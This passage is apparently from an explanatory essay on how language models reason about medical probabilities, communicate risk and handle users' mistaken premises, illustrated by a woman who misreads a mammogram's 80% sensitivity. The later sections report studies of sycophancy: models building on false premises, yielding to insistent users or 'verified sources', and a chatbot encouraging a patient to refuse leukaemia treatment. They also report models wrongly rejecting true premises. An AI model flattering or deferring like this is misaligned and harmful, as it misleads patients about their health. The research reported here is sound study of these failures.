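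In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to diagnosis. They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on patients with possible heart disease or diabetes and on children with a fever or unexplained crying. Each model estimated the probability that a patient had the condition and, in a separate conversation about the same patient, chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

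Suppose a model gives two patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses one and clears the other. If the patients it diagnoses tend to be the ones who have the disease, its choices reflect information that the 30% left out. Yamin and colleagues checked for this by predicting each choice from the stated probability, then adding the true diagnosis to see whether the prediction improved. In all sixteen combinations of model and condition, one statistical test found a link between choices and true diagnoses that the stated probabilities did not explain. The link was often weak. Adding the diagnosis improved the prediction by less than 5% in nine of the sixteen combinations, and by at most 23%.

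A model should also diagnose a condition more often when it states a higher probability for that condition. GPT-5 at high effort passed this check for all four conditions. Llama 4 Scout failed it in half of the comparisons between diagnosing diabetes and ruling it out.

Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning also moved their estimates, by about 14 percentage points for GPT-5, 20 for DeepSeek R1 and 27 for Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues didn't measure whether the estimates improved. Even when the prompt stayed the same, repeated estimates for a patient had a standard deviation of about 10 points. That would matter little for a patient whose chance is 50%, but it could turn the woman's 8% into 18%. The spread may be narrower for rare conditions.

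Their last check compares a probability for a whole group with the probabilities for its parts. If half the women at a clinic have a lump and a 9% chance of cancer, and the other half have no lump and a 1% chance, the average chance for all the women has to be 5%. The language models' figures missed such averages by substantially more than an ordinary statistical model's did, and no language model was consistently the best. GPT-5 at high effort, which did well when its choices had to match its probabilities, had no clear advantage here.

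This matters for an assistant that asks the woman why she had the scan. It might give one figure before she mentions a lump and another afterwards, and the change between them should reflect how much difference a lump makes. These experiments don't measure base-rate neglect itself, because Yamin and colleagues didn't separate the weight a model gave the base rate from the weight it gave the patient's symptoms.

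### Doctors, nurses and an infinite likelihood ratio

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now well behind the best models, on a task that Cao and others had given to people in 2019. A man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimates the chance that the man is the doctor, then estimates it again after being told that one of them (the man in some sessions, the woman in others) recently performed surgery. It also estimates what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery. Vitali and Banaji used the first estimate and these shares from each session to calculate the answer given by Bayes' rule, then compared it with the model's second estimate.

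Before hearing about the surgery, Claude typically gave the man a 67% chance of being the doctor and GPT-4o gave him 73%. Both models then put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0% in at least 99% of sessions. That makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so by the models' own figures, whoever performed the surgery was certain to be the doctor. Their final estimates were close to 100% but often below it. People allowed that a few nurses might perform surgery, and their final estimates were close to what their own figures implied.

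The order of the questions changed the models' answers. All 210 of Claude's final estimates were 100% when it estimated the shares first, but its typical final estimate was 95% when it estimated them last. GPT-4o also showed a large order effect, and people showed a smaller one. Estimating the shares first made Claude more consistent, presumably because its 0% was already in the conversation when it made its final estimate.

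The task is a weak test of base-rate neglect. If only doctors perform surgery, then anyone who performs surgery is a doctor, whatever the base rate. A model that used the base rate correctly and one that ignored it would both answer 100%. With mammograms, many healthy women test positive, so the base rate has a large effect on the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

### Condemning people who use base rates

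Vitali and Banaji also asked the models to judge someone else's reasoning. Each model first made its own estimates about a pilot and a flight attendant. After some unrelated questions, it read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and that "Person X" thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. The model rated this statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice.

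People typically gave ratings of 3 or 4, slightly below neutral on average. GPT-4o typically gave 2 on all four scales. Claude typically gave 1, and it gave the lowest possible rating for fairness and justice every time. In a pilot study where the models divided imaginary money, Claude gave Person X nothing for this view and 15 cents for the view that the man and woman were equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave about the same amount in both cases.

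Vitali and Banaji call this *Bayesian hypocrisy*, because the models had used the same kind of base rate in their own estimates. The charge has some merit, since both models initially rated the man as more likely to be the doctor or the pilot. But the low rating they gave Person X for accuracy is defensible. In the earlier study, the models had estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery. If that is right, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors, and Person X is wrong. This defense doesn't apply to people who think some nurses perform surgery.

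Another pilot study gives better evidence for the charge. Person X made the same kind of judgment about butchers, firefighters and construction workers. Many people who aren't butchers can carve a pig, so the share of men and women among butchers does affect who is likely to be one. The models still rated Person X well below neutral for all three jobs. People rated Person X less harshly than they had for the judgment about doctors, and their ratings for the construction worker did not differ reliably from neutral. But the models made no calculations for these jobs and only said whether the man was more, less or equally likely to hold each one. If a model answered "equally likely", its low rating of Person X was consistent with that answer and so not hypocritical, though the answer may have been a mistake about base rates.

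The models were probably reacting to a stereotype about women and not to base rates in general. Medical risk often depends on sex as well. For example, a breast lump is more likely to be cancer in a woman than in a man. Vitali and Banaji did not test medical statements like that one. An assistant that treated such statements as prejudice would correct users who had used a base rate properly.

### When the user leaves out the base rate

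None of these studies reproduces the woman's message, which contains nothing to prompt the model to account for how common cancer is. Jhang supplied the base rate. Rodman and colleagues did not, but they asked GPT-4 for the chance of disease before the test, a strong reminder that this figure matters. Vitali and Banaji also asked for a starting estimate, and Yamin and colleagues gave the models details about each patient.

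Even a model with perfect arithmetic could give her a range of answers, because it has to choose the missing figures. If it picks a base rate between 0.5% and 2% and a false-positive rate between 5% and 9.6%, its answer could fall anywhere from 4% to 25%. That range is too wide for an assistant to give her 8% as a definite answer, but all of it is far below 80%. Even with the lower false-positive rate, 80% would be right only if the base rate were 20%. For a woman at routine screening, rough figures are enough to show that 80% is wrong, as long as the model includes them in its calculation.

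Using a wrong base rate and overlooking the base rate entirely are different faults. A model can fix the first by looking up, for example, how common breast cancer is at forty. Better medical sources won't fix the second, because the model won't search them for the figure.

A researcher could use the slope to tell these faults apart. She could write several versions of the woman's message that differ only in why the woman had the mammogram, such as routine screening, a strong family history or a lump. The model would estimate the woman's chance of cancer in each version and, in separate conversations, how common cancer is among women like her. If its estimates of her chance barely changed while its base-rate estimates rose from 1% to 9%, it would be neglecting figures it could supply when asked. If its estimates of her chance rose with a slope near 1 but its base-rate estimates were wrong,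 it would need better information about breast cancer.

The researcher would have to ask the model directly for the woman's chance of cancer, because a model that only describes the appointment gives no figure to measure. A good slope would therefore show that the model can work out her risk, but not that it would contradict a user who has already said the risk is 80%.

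## How chatbots put risk into words for laypeople

An assistant could correctly calculate that the woman has an 8% chance of cancer but tell her only that most positive mammograms are false alarms. That is true, but it gives her no figure to compare with her own estimate of 80%. To convey the risk, the assistant has to state the figure in words and numbers that she will read correctly. Current models rarely get the textbook calculation wrong, so their explanations may now be weaker than their calculations.

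Many people now get such explanations from chatbots. The health research group KFF (2026) found that 29% of American adults use AI tools for health information at least once a month, up from 17% two years earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) invited American users to connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT. Microsoft offers a similar service, Copilot Health, and says its consumer products receive well over 50 million health questions a day. A connected record might show whether the woman went for routine screening or because of a lump, so the assistant would not have to ask.

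### What people get when they ask about screening

Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI*, tested whether chatbots give people the facts they need to decide about cancer screening. They wrote 18 questions about mammography and 18 about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. They put each question 20 times to each of three models that were free to use in Germany in summer 2024: OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and the Mistral model behind the chatbot Le Chat. This made 2,160 prompts in total.

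The questions covered six topics, including benefits, harms, the quality of the evidence and the meaning of a positive result. Each topic had three versions, which assumed different amounts of knowledge. On test results, the least informed version asked what a positive result means, the middle version asked for the positive predictive value, and the best informed version gave information for calculating it.

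Raters scored each answer on two scales without knowing which model had written it. MAPPinfo is an established checklist for health information, but some of its items, such as authorship and graphics, hardly apply to a chatbot. ebmNucleus, a newer scale drawn from a German guideline, focuses on what people need to make a decision. An answer about test results earned full marks on ebmNucleus only if it gave the positive predictive value. It got the lowest mark if it didn't hint that the test could be wrong, or if it mentioned missed cancers but not false alarms. The second kind of answer could frighten the woman with the mammogram even more.

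Chatbots gave better answers to better-informed questions. The effect was very large on ebmNucleus, partly because a chatbot is likely to give the positive predictive value when the question mentions it. Even with the best-informed questions, ChatGPT and Gemini earned less than half of the available points. Le Chat did somewhat better.

In October 2024, Rebitschek and colleagues let 300 British adults ask the same three models their own questions about breast or prostate cancer screening. Participants could send up to four messages and sent three on average, typically about seven words long. For the half who had no help, the answers scored about 17% of the maximum on MAPPinfo and 13% on ebmNucleus. People with more education and more experience of chatbots got better information, but those who used chatbots more often for health questions got worse information after the researchers adjusted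 for the other differences.

The scores are so low partly because of the task. Participants had to find out about screening in general, and a broad request such as "Tell me about breast cancer screening" tends to produce an overview of several tests with few figures for any of them. The researchers judged that this affected 18 of the 27 points on ebmNucleus but only 8 of the 38 on MAPPinfo. Also, nobody in the study had a positive result to interpret, so many had no reason to ask about the positive predictive value.

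The other half of the participants first read one sentence of advice, the OARS rule, which was to find out their Options, the Advantages and Risks of each, and how "Steady" (likely) these were. They got answers that scored higher on both scales, but the advice accounted for only about 5% of the variation in MAPPinfo scores and 4% in ebmNucleus scores. It increased the average length of people's messages from 7.3 words to 8.2.

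This prompt aid would probably do little for the woman with the mammogram. It doesn't tell her to ask what a positive result means, and she won't think to ask, because she has misread a number and believes she already knows how likely cancer is. Rebitschek and colleagues suggest that developers could build the rule into a chatbot's instructions. This would help people who never see the advice, but the researchers worry that users might then think less for themselves.

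All three models are far out of date, and current ones may score much higher. But even a very high score wouldn't settle how much a reply should add to what the user asked. The woman asked about an appointment, and a reply can cover that thoroughly without mentioning her risk.

### Answers without a number

Chatbots sometimes give no figure even when the question is about probability. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) tested chatbots with questions written in the style of patients asking what a word such as "rare" or "common" meant for them. The questions covered mild and severe conditions, and some used anxious language. In March 2025 the researchers put 800 questions to each of four models and counted the answers that gave no numerical interpretation of the word.

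| Answers with no number | All questions | Severe condition | Anxious wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Grok 2.0 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 38.5% | 42.8% |

Across the four models, anxious wording multiplied the odds of getting no number by 4.63, and a severe condition multiplied them by 3.25. These odds ratios work like a test's likelihood ratio. If a model left out the number half the time (odds of 1 to 1), anxious wording would raise the odds to 4.63 to 1, a probability of 82%. The woman with the mammogram is probably anxious, and cancer is severe. If the two effects multiply, her odds of getting no number would be about 15 to 1, a probability of 94%.

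Anxious questions drew answers that were 69% longer and slightly easier to read, but less likely to include numbers. Patients generally say they prefer numbers, though some doctors might also leave them out to be kind.

The models could give numbers. In a second experiment, Jackson and colleagues used the system message (the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's question) to require a number, and got one for every word. A developer who wants an assistant to state risks as numbers could probably achieve most of that by adding a sentence or two to the system message.

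In this test, though, an answer could reasonably have left out a number if it explained that the meaning of "common" depends on who wrote it. An assistant that has just worked out the woman's chance of cancer doesn't have that reason to leave it out.

### What "common" means

European guidelines on medicine labels assign fixed ranges to a few frequency words. A side effect is "common" if it affects between 1% and 10% of the people who take the drug. Jackson and colleagues compared these ranges with the average numbers people gave the words in earlier studies, and with the models' answers to calm questions about mild conditions.

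| Word | European range | People's average | Models' average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 60% | 65% | 42% and 80% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 59% | 36% | 16.5% and 65.5% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 18% | 12% | 9.5% and 15% |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10% | 4% | 1.6% and 6% |

Drug labels use words like "common" to describe how frequent a side effect is relative to other side effects. Most side effects of most drugs affect very few people, so a headache that 2% of patients get is common by comparison. Someone reading the leaflet at home is more likely to think of the everyday sense, as in colds being common in winter. The chatbots learned from everyday writing and interpreted the words in that sense too. Claude's figure for "common" was the closest to the guideline but still above its upper limit, and ChatGPT's was nearly four times that limit.

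If a drug's leaflet lists nausea as common and a chatbot tells a user that this means about 38%, she may give up a drug that makes at most one person in ten feel sick. Jackson and colleagues warn that chatbots could amplify such misunderstandings. To avoid this, a chatbot would have to recognise that the word came from a European drug label and look up the definition.

In 33 of the 40 combinations of model and word, the number the model assigned to the word also changed significantly when the question was worded anxiously or the condition was severe.

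An assistant should tell the woman that her chance of cancer is 8%, because none of these words suits that figure. The European definition would call this risk "common", but people take that word to mean about 59%. People take "rare" to mean about 10%, which is the closest match, but the European range for "rare" ends at one in a thousand, and hardly any doctor would call an 8% chance of cancer rare. "Possible" is no safer, since people put it at 43% on average and the four models' figures ranged from 14% to 56%.

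### Choosing a word for a number

An assistant usually has to go in the other direction, from a figure to a description. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested nine models on this, separating the *likelihood* of an event from the *uncertainty* of the estimate. Suppose 4 of the 50 women with positive mammograms at a small clinic had cancer, and 400 of 5,000 at a large one. The likelihood is 8% at both, but the small clinic's true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 19%, while the large clinic's figure is accurate to within a percentage point.

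Each prompt contained 100 estimates of the probability of some event, such as a patient having cancer or a region being hit by floods. The model picked one of seven labels for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on whether its labels followed the order of the numbers. A model would lose points for calling a 35% chance "likely" and a 65% chance "unlikely", and for any labels it never used.

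GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood. It always gave the same label for the same estimates, and its labels were, on average, within about 8 percentage points of the meanings experts had given them. The next best model scored 0.78. Most of the nine models were small ones that people can run on their own computers, and these did much worse.

GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 for uncertainty, and no model scored above 0.40. All of them used middling labels such as "somewhat certain", whether the estimates were tightly bunched or more scattered. The scores did not improve when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave the models the summary figures directly, leaving nothing to calculate. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in the wording rather than the arithmetic.

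The score of 0.37 probably understates how well GPT-5.4 did. The researchers had scored it against the size of an imaginary sample behind each set of estimates. When they scored it against how widely the estimates varied, the result rose to 0.57. A model also lost points for never using "completely uncertain", even though the phrase would have been a poor description of any of the sets. Even in the most scattered ones, the standard deviation was only about 7 percentage points.

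Still, "somewhat certain" wouldn't help the woman with the mammogram. The assistant had to choose the figures behind her 8%, and other sensible choices give anything from 4% to 25%. The assistant can tell her that range instead.

### Percentages by default

Counts of people make the 8% much easier to follow than percentages do, but a model may not use them unless someone asks. Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations*, tried a children's puzzle on three models that reason before answering. A girl has hidden a card in one of three books, one of which is next to a cat. The card is next to the cat 90% of the time. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when it isn't. The cat says the card is not next to it.

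The puzzle is easy with counts. Of 100 hidden cards, 90 are next to the cat, and the cat lies about roughly 18 of them. The other 10 are elsewhere, and the cat tells the truth about 9. So the cat says that a card is elsewhere 27 times, and in 18 of those cases the card is next to it.

When given no hint about method, none of the models used natural frequencies. DeepSeek R1 used Bayes' formula and chose the right book, while OpenAI's o3-mini chose the wrong one. Gemini Flash 2.0 was right in one attempt and wrong in another, with faulty reasoning both times. Araya concluded that the models default to percentages and, in several cases, to Bayes' formula.

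Asking for natural frequencies helped only some of the time. o3-mini solved the puzzle with the formula and then again with 1,000 imagined cases. DeepSeek switched between formats for more than 7,000 words and ended with a probability of 50% instead of 67%. Gemini turned only one of the percentages into cases. Araya then asked for an explanation for a twelve-year-old, with blocks of two colours. o3-mini's final answer was short and correct. DeepSeek counted the blocks correctly but gave some of them the wrong colour, and Gemini counted the cat's 18 lies but left out the 9 true statements.

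This test covered only one puzzle, three models from early 2025 and thirteen attempts. The puzzle was also not medical, and the models would have seen many medical explanations that use counts. Much of the switching happened in the reasoning before the answer, which most users never read. If a model calculates in percentages and then explains the result in counts, the user loses nothing. Still, the test gives developers a reason to read the finished explanations, because instructing a model to use natural frequencies may not be enough to make it use them.

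### What gets lost in conversation

A clear and correct reply may still not help if the user hasn't said enough or remembers the wrong part. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine themselves in written medical cases. Each case described the symptoms, history and lifestyle of someone deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose among five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they were considering. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

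| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Compared with chatbot users, people without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and were about equally good at choosing the level of care.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that users began 16 of them with an incomplete description of their symptoms. In 7 of the 16, the user later supplied more symptoms, sometimes because the model had asked. Several users asked mainly closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the answers they got. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 65% to 75% of conversations, about twice as often as users later named one.

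So people were often shown the right answer and didn't use it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that people then listed, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better. Many users would not expect this. In KFF's poll, 69% of those who use AI for health information at least monthly were confident that they could tell whether it was true.

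The replies were unreliable too. Two users described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One reply recommended lying down in a dark room, and the other recommended emergency care.

Bean and colleagues collected these data between August and October 2024, and newer models probably give better advice and ask better questions. The participants also weren't ill, and nobody asked them to interpret a probability. But like many of them, the woman left out relevant information when she didn't say why she had the mammogram. A reply full of figures would also make it easier for her to take away the wrong one.

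Developers can't easily find such problems by having a second model play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than real people did. The simulation results also didn't predict which cases real people would find hard.

A reply also has to make clear what the user should do next. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on seeking care, warns that ambiguous advice can delay treatment or send people to a doctor needlessly. It cites a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests may account for part of those rates.

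### A reply to the woman with the mammogram

Using the textbook figures, an assistant could answer her like this:

> At the follow-up appointment, staff will usually take more mammogram pictures and may do an ultrasound. If an area still looks suspicious, they may suggest a biopsy, which means testing a small piece of tissue. I'd encourage you to go even if you feel well. Your chance of having breast cancer is probably much lower than 80%. For a 40-year-old woman with no symptoms who went for routine screening, it is about 8%, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 4% to 25%. Of 1,000 women like that, about 103 get a positive result, and 8 of those 103 have cancer. The 80% is about women who have cancer. Ten of the 1,000 do, and the mammogram finds 8 of them. Did you or your doctor notice a lump or another change before the mammogram? If so, your chance could be higher.

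The reply starts with the appointment because that is what she asked about. It puts "Please go even if you feel well" before any figures so that she reads it before learning that her chance is lower than she thought. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study tended to underestimate how urgently they needed care, whether or not they used a chatbot.

"Probably much lower than 80%" repeats the user's number so that she knows which belief the assistant is correcting. The assistant says "probably" because she hasn't said why she had the scan. The next sentence gives the figure instead of a word such as "unlikely", which people read as about 18%. It also describes the women the 8% applies to, so if she had found a lump, she could see that she isn't one of them.

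The explanation uses only counts, begins with the women who test positive and names the group that each count comes from.

Telling the user that "the 80% is about women who have cancer" addresses the inverse fallacy. It also confirms the fact she started with, that the mammogram detects 80% of cancers, and corrects only the conclusion she drew from it.

The range of 4% to 25% is more informative for her than "somewhat uncertain", but it adds two numbers to a reply that already has plenty. An assistant could cut this line first to shorten the reply, or it could narrow the range if it were able to look up the false-positive rate of her screening programme.

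The question about a lump comes last so that she gets a usable answer even if she never replies. Whether she has a lump is the detail most likely to change the estimate, and she may not have realised it was relevant.

The reply is about 150 words long, compared with 188 for the typical answer in Rebitschek and colleagues' study of laypeople. Researchers have tested several parts of the reply separately, but knowing how well the whole reply works would require a trial with real patients.

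If she writes back that she had found a lump, the assistant should replace the 8% and redo the counts. Of 1,000 women in their forties with a lump, about 48 have cancer, and 38 of those test positive. About 91 of the other 952 also test positive, so 38 of the 129 women with a positive result have cancer, or roughly 30%. The assistant should say that this figure is also rough and perhaps too high, since mammograms can produce more false alarms in women with symptoms than in those at routine screening.

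## Whether models notice and correct a user's mistaken premise

Suppose the woman with the mammogram asks, "Since I have an 80% chance of cancer, which treatment is best?" An assistant could carefully compare surgery, radiotherapy and drugs. Even if everything in the comparison were accurate, she would come away more convinced that she probably has cancer.

The fourth premise of the argument for correction is that a model can tell which users are mistaken. To do this, the model has to work out the right answer and also notice an error that nobody asked it to look for. Researchers have found that models let many such errors pass, and that telling a model to look for errors makes it reject many true premises.

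### Premises inside questions

The woman's question presupposes the 80% figure and asks about something else. You can recognise a presupposition by changing the question and checking whether it still assumes the claim. "Since I have an 80% chance of cancer, should I see a surgeon?" presupposes the same figure, and answering either "yes" or "no" accepts it. To reject the figure, the assistant has to dispute it instead of answering the question. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1978 paper by Jerrold Kaplan on such questions and treats denying the false presupposition as the appropriate reply.

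An assistant that compared treatments would build on the woman's error, because the comparison is only useful to her if she probably has cancer. An assistant that only described the follow-up appointment, which she originally asked about, would leave the error uncorrected but wouldn't build on it, because the appointment is much the same whether her chance of cancer is 8% or 80%.

A reply can also correct an error and then continue as if it were true. "Your chance is nearer 8%. That said, here are the main treatments for breast cancer" does both, and if the second part runs to a page, she may forget the first. She has no diagnosis yet, so a better reply would give the 8%, describe the follow-up tests and discuss treatment only if a biopsy finds cancer.

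### Why models go along

People usually accept the unstated assumptions in what others say, a habit called accommodation. If a colleague says she has to collect her daughter from school, nobody asks her to prove that she has a daughter. Such assumptions are nearly always true, and questioning each one would make conversation exhausting. Models learn from text full of this habit. In *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (2026), Myra Cheng, Robert Hawkins and Dan Jurafsky explain models' failures to challenge harmful beliefs along these lines. Epistemic vigilance is the checking that makes accommodation safe for people, who let small assumptions pass but question surprising ones.

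Training adds a second pressure, because developers adjust models using people's ratings of their replies, and people often prefer replies that agree with them. This encourages *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) suggests that models may treat a belief expressed in a question as a sign of the answer the user wants. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) points to how models learn to be helpful. They typically learn that this means answering the question asked, and the person who asked it often decides the reward.

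Lack of knowledge can't explain all of these failures. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes models that complied with illogical medical requests even though they had the knowledge to object. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found a similar pattern in *Minerva-7B*, a small model. It paired 25 facts with falsehoods and phrased each falsehood five ways. The model mostly failed to state the fact when the wording presupposed the falsehood. It correctly answered all 20 control questions, which had true premises.

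Some deference is reasonable. The woman may have heard the 80% from a doctor who examined her, so her claim is weak evidence that she has something worse than a routine positive result. A model that follows Bayes' rule should therefore raise its estimate slightly. *BASIL* (2025) measures sycophancy as a departure from Bayesian updating, so that not every change in a model's estimate counts as sycophancy. According to Northeastern University, its researchers found that models defer too much. Telling a model "I think this is going to happen" made it rate the outcome as more likely, and moving towards users' judgments significantly increased its reasoning errors.

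Models may defer more to a source than to a user. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note saying that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. The note led seven of the models to change between 45% and 88% of the answers they had gotten right without it. The same wrong answer usually had less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert. Kumar and Chopra could also alter the internal activity of three models to suppress deference to sources while leaving much of the deference to users intact, and vice versa. Training a model to resist users' mistaken claims may therefore do little to reduce its deference to sources.

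The woman probably got her 80% from a leaflet or a website. If she writes "the leaflet says I have an 80% chance", a model may be less likely to contradict the claim than if she had presented it as her own guess. The assistant also has to explain that the leaflet is right about the test's sensitivity but that she has misread it.

### Errors that models leave standing

Zhu and colleagues collected 994 myths about cancer and its treatment and had language models turn them into patients' questions. Cancer specialists checked the questions and kept 585. In one question, a user's mother has advanced lymphoma, and her friends have told her that nobody will treat it at that stage. The user asks what to expect. One model sympathetically described palliative and hospice care but didn't mention that doctors can sometimes cure even advanced lymphoma.

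In the first version of the study, from April 2025, no model fully corrected more than 30% of the false presuppositions. A revised version in October added newer models, and the best of them, GPT-5, reached 42.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower, and GPT-4o scored 5.8%.

These rates are low partly because of the study's design. Zhu and colleagues kept a question only if the model that first answered it had missed the error, and about half of their candidate questions were ones GPT-4o had missed. They also counted a partial correction as a failure. So GPT-5 would probably correct more than 42% of ordinary patients' errors. The result still helps show what goes wrong, because the models didn't lack medical knowledge. In a preliminary study, three cancer doctors rated answers to 25 questions from a cancer charity's website without knowing who had written the answers.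 GPT-4 Turbo's answers averaged 4.13 out of 5, and those from the charity's social workers averaged 3.20.

Zhu and colleagues tested a system in which several copies of GPT-4o play medical staff and discuss the case. It corrected fewer errors than GPT-4o did alone. The researchers suspect that role-play encourages models to build on the patient's assumptions.

Sambara and colleagues found 1,103 exchanges on a Reddit forum in which a verified clinician had answered a different question from the one the patient asked, because the original rested on a mistake. One of their illustrations is close to the woman's case. A patient who has found a small bump under an armpit asks for the best treatments for lymphoma. A chatbot lists chemotherapy and radiation, while the doctor supplies the base rate the patient left out, replying that lymphoma is quite rare and that the bump could well be a harmless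 skin irritation.

The researchers gave 100 of the real questions to five models. They scored separately whether each reply corrected at least one false assumption and whether it still gave the advice that followed from the assumption.

| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Accommodated one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 72% | 80% |
| MedGemma-27b | 71% | 74% |
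| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 74% |

GPT-5's two figures add up to 161%, so it did both in at least 61 of the 100 replies. In one example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has a red, injured toe and asks how to remove a splinter. She needs a doctor urgently, because people with diabetes can develop serious foot infections. GPT-5 warned her about infection and then explained how to approach the splinter. Physicians who read ten replies in which GPT-5 had corrected an error found that the correction took up 5% of the text or less in three of them.

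Listing each patient's false assumptions in the prompt did not fully solve this. GPT-5 then corrected at least one every time but still accommodated them in 60% of replies. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of accommodation fell further, from 60% to 33%. Noticing an error and declining to build on it seem to be separate skills, and the second matters at least as much for the woman who asks about treatment.

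Reasoning before answering helps models a little. Sathyanathan and colleagues took about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge and turned each into five prompts, from a neutral question to a demand for an article proving the claim. With reasoning switched on, models were right roughly 2 to 11 percentage points more often overall, but they left between 26% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 42% (GPT-OSS 20B) of false claims unchallenged. Those averages include the neutral questions, which presuppose nothing. For the most demanding prompts, the range was 37% to 70%.

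The woman's "since I have an 80% chance" is firmer than a neutral question but much milder than a demand for a one-sided article, so the worst rates probably don't apply to her. Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies that supported false claims, along with the reasoning behind them. In 57%, the model expressed some uncertainty before supporting the claim, but a user who sees only the confident reply wouldn't know that.

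### When the user has a number or argues back

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, come closest to testing what happens when a user states a wrong probability. They wrote or adapted 20 problems in which intuition misleads people and gave them to 16 configurations of recent models, which averaged 59% accuracy. They then added a section to each prompt that began "My take" and stated the wrong answer a person would typically give.

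The wrong number alone lowered accuracy by 11% relative to each model's earlier score. Adding a flawed justification written by the researchers led to a drop of 7%, perhaps because a model can find fault with bad reasoning. When the justification came from another model that had got the problem wrong, the drop was 34%, enough to lower a score of 59% to 39%. Every model was affected, and reasoning did not clearly protect against the effect.

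The woman also gives a number and a reason for it. These results suggest that her message would be even more misleading if she had pasted in another chatbot's mistaken explanation. But Avena and colleagues asked the models for the probability, while she asks about treatment. A model could calculate her chance of cancer correctly when asked for it, despite her 80% figure, and still answer her question about treatment without correcting that figure.

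A model also has to maintain its correction when the user disagrees. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) had nine models diagnose 1,391 written cases, then had another model, playing the patient, insist three times on a different condition. The patient added no symptoms or other medical facts. The models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a plausible alternative. For plausible alternatives, the rates for the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were 10.7% and 15.7%.

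The models changed their leading diagnosis even more often, in 65% of conversations, when the patient expressed mild doubt without suggesting an alternative. If the woman replied "That doesn't sound right" to her 8%, a model that behaved this way might replace it with a third number that neither she nor the model had grounds for.

The most persuasive simulated patient claimed to have an unusual case that doctors had dismissed for years. In effect, this patient claimed to be an exception to the base rate without giving a reason that would change it. Models adopted the patient's belief 43% of the time on average, though Claude Sonnet 5 did so only 9.3% of the time. Manoranjan and colleagues open with a real case of this type. Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia, became convinced, with a chatbot's encouragement, that he had a rare complication, and refused the treatment his oncologist recommended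 until it was too late.

The researchers switched off reasoning in all nine models, and the simulated patients used more medical language than most people would. Even so, an assistant should be ready for the woman to disagree. It has reason to change the 8% if she mentions a new fact, such as a lump, but not if she only repeats the 80% more firmly.

### Correcting people who are right

Developers could instruct a model to check every premise, but methods that catch more false premises usually also reject more true ones. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) found this pattern across almost all the models and question sets tested. It compared many methods, some that ask the model whether a question contains a false presupposition and others that have it list the presuppositions, check each one against documents and then write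 a reply.

The researchers traced the problem to the checking step, where the models tended to reject whatever they couldn't confirm. Gemini 3 Flash, with web search, rejected 96 of 100 false premises about cancer, but it also rejected 80 of 116 true ones (69%).

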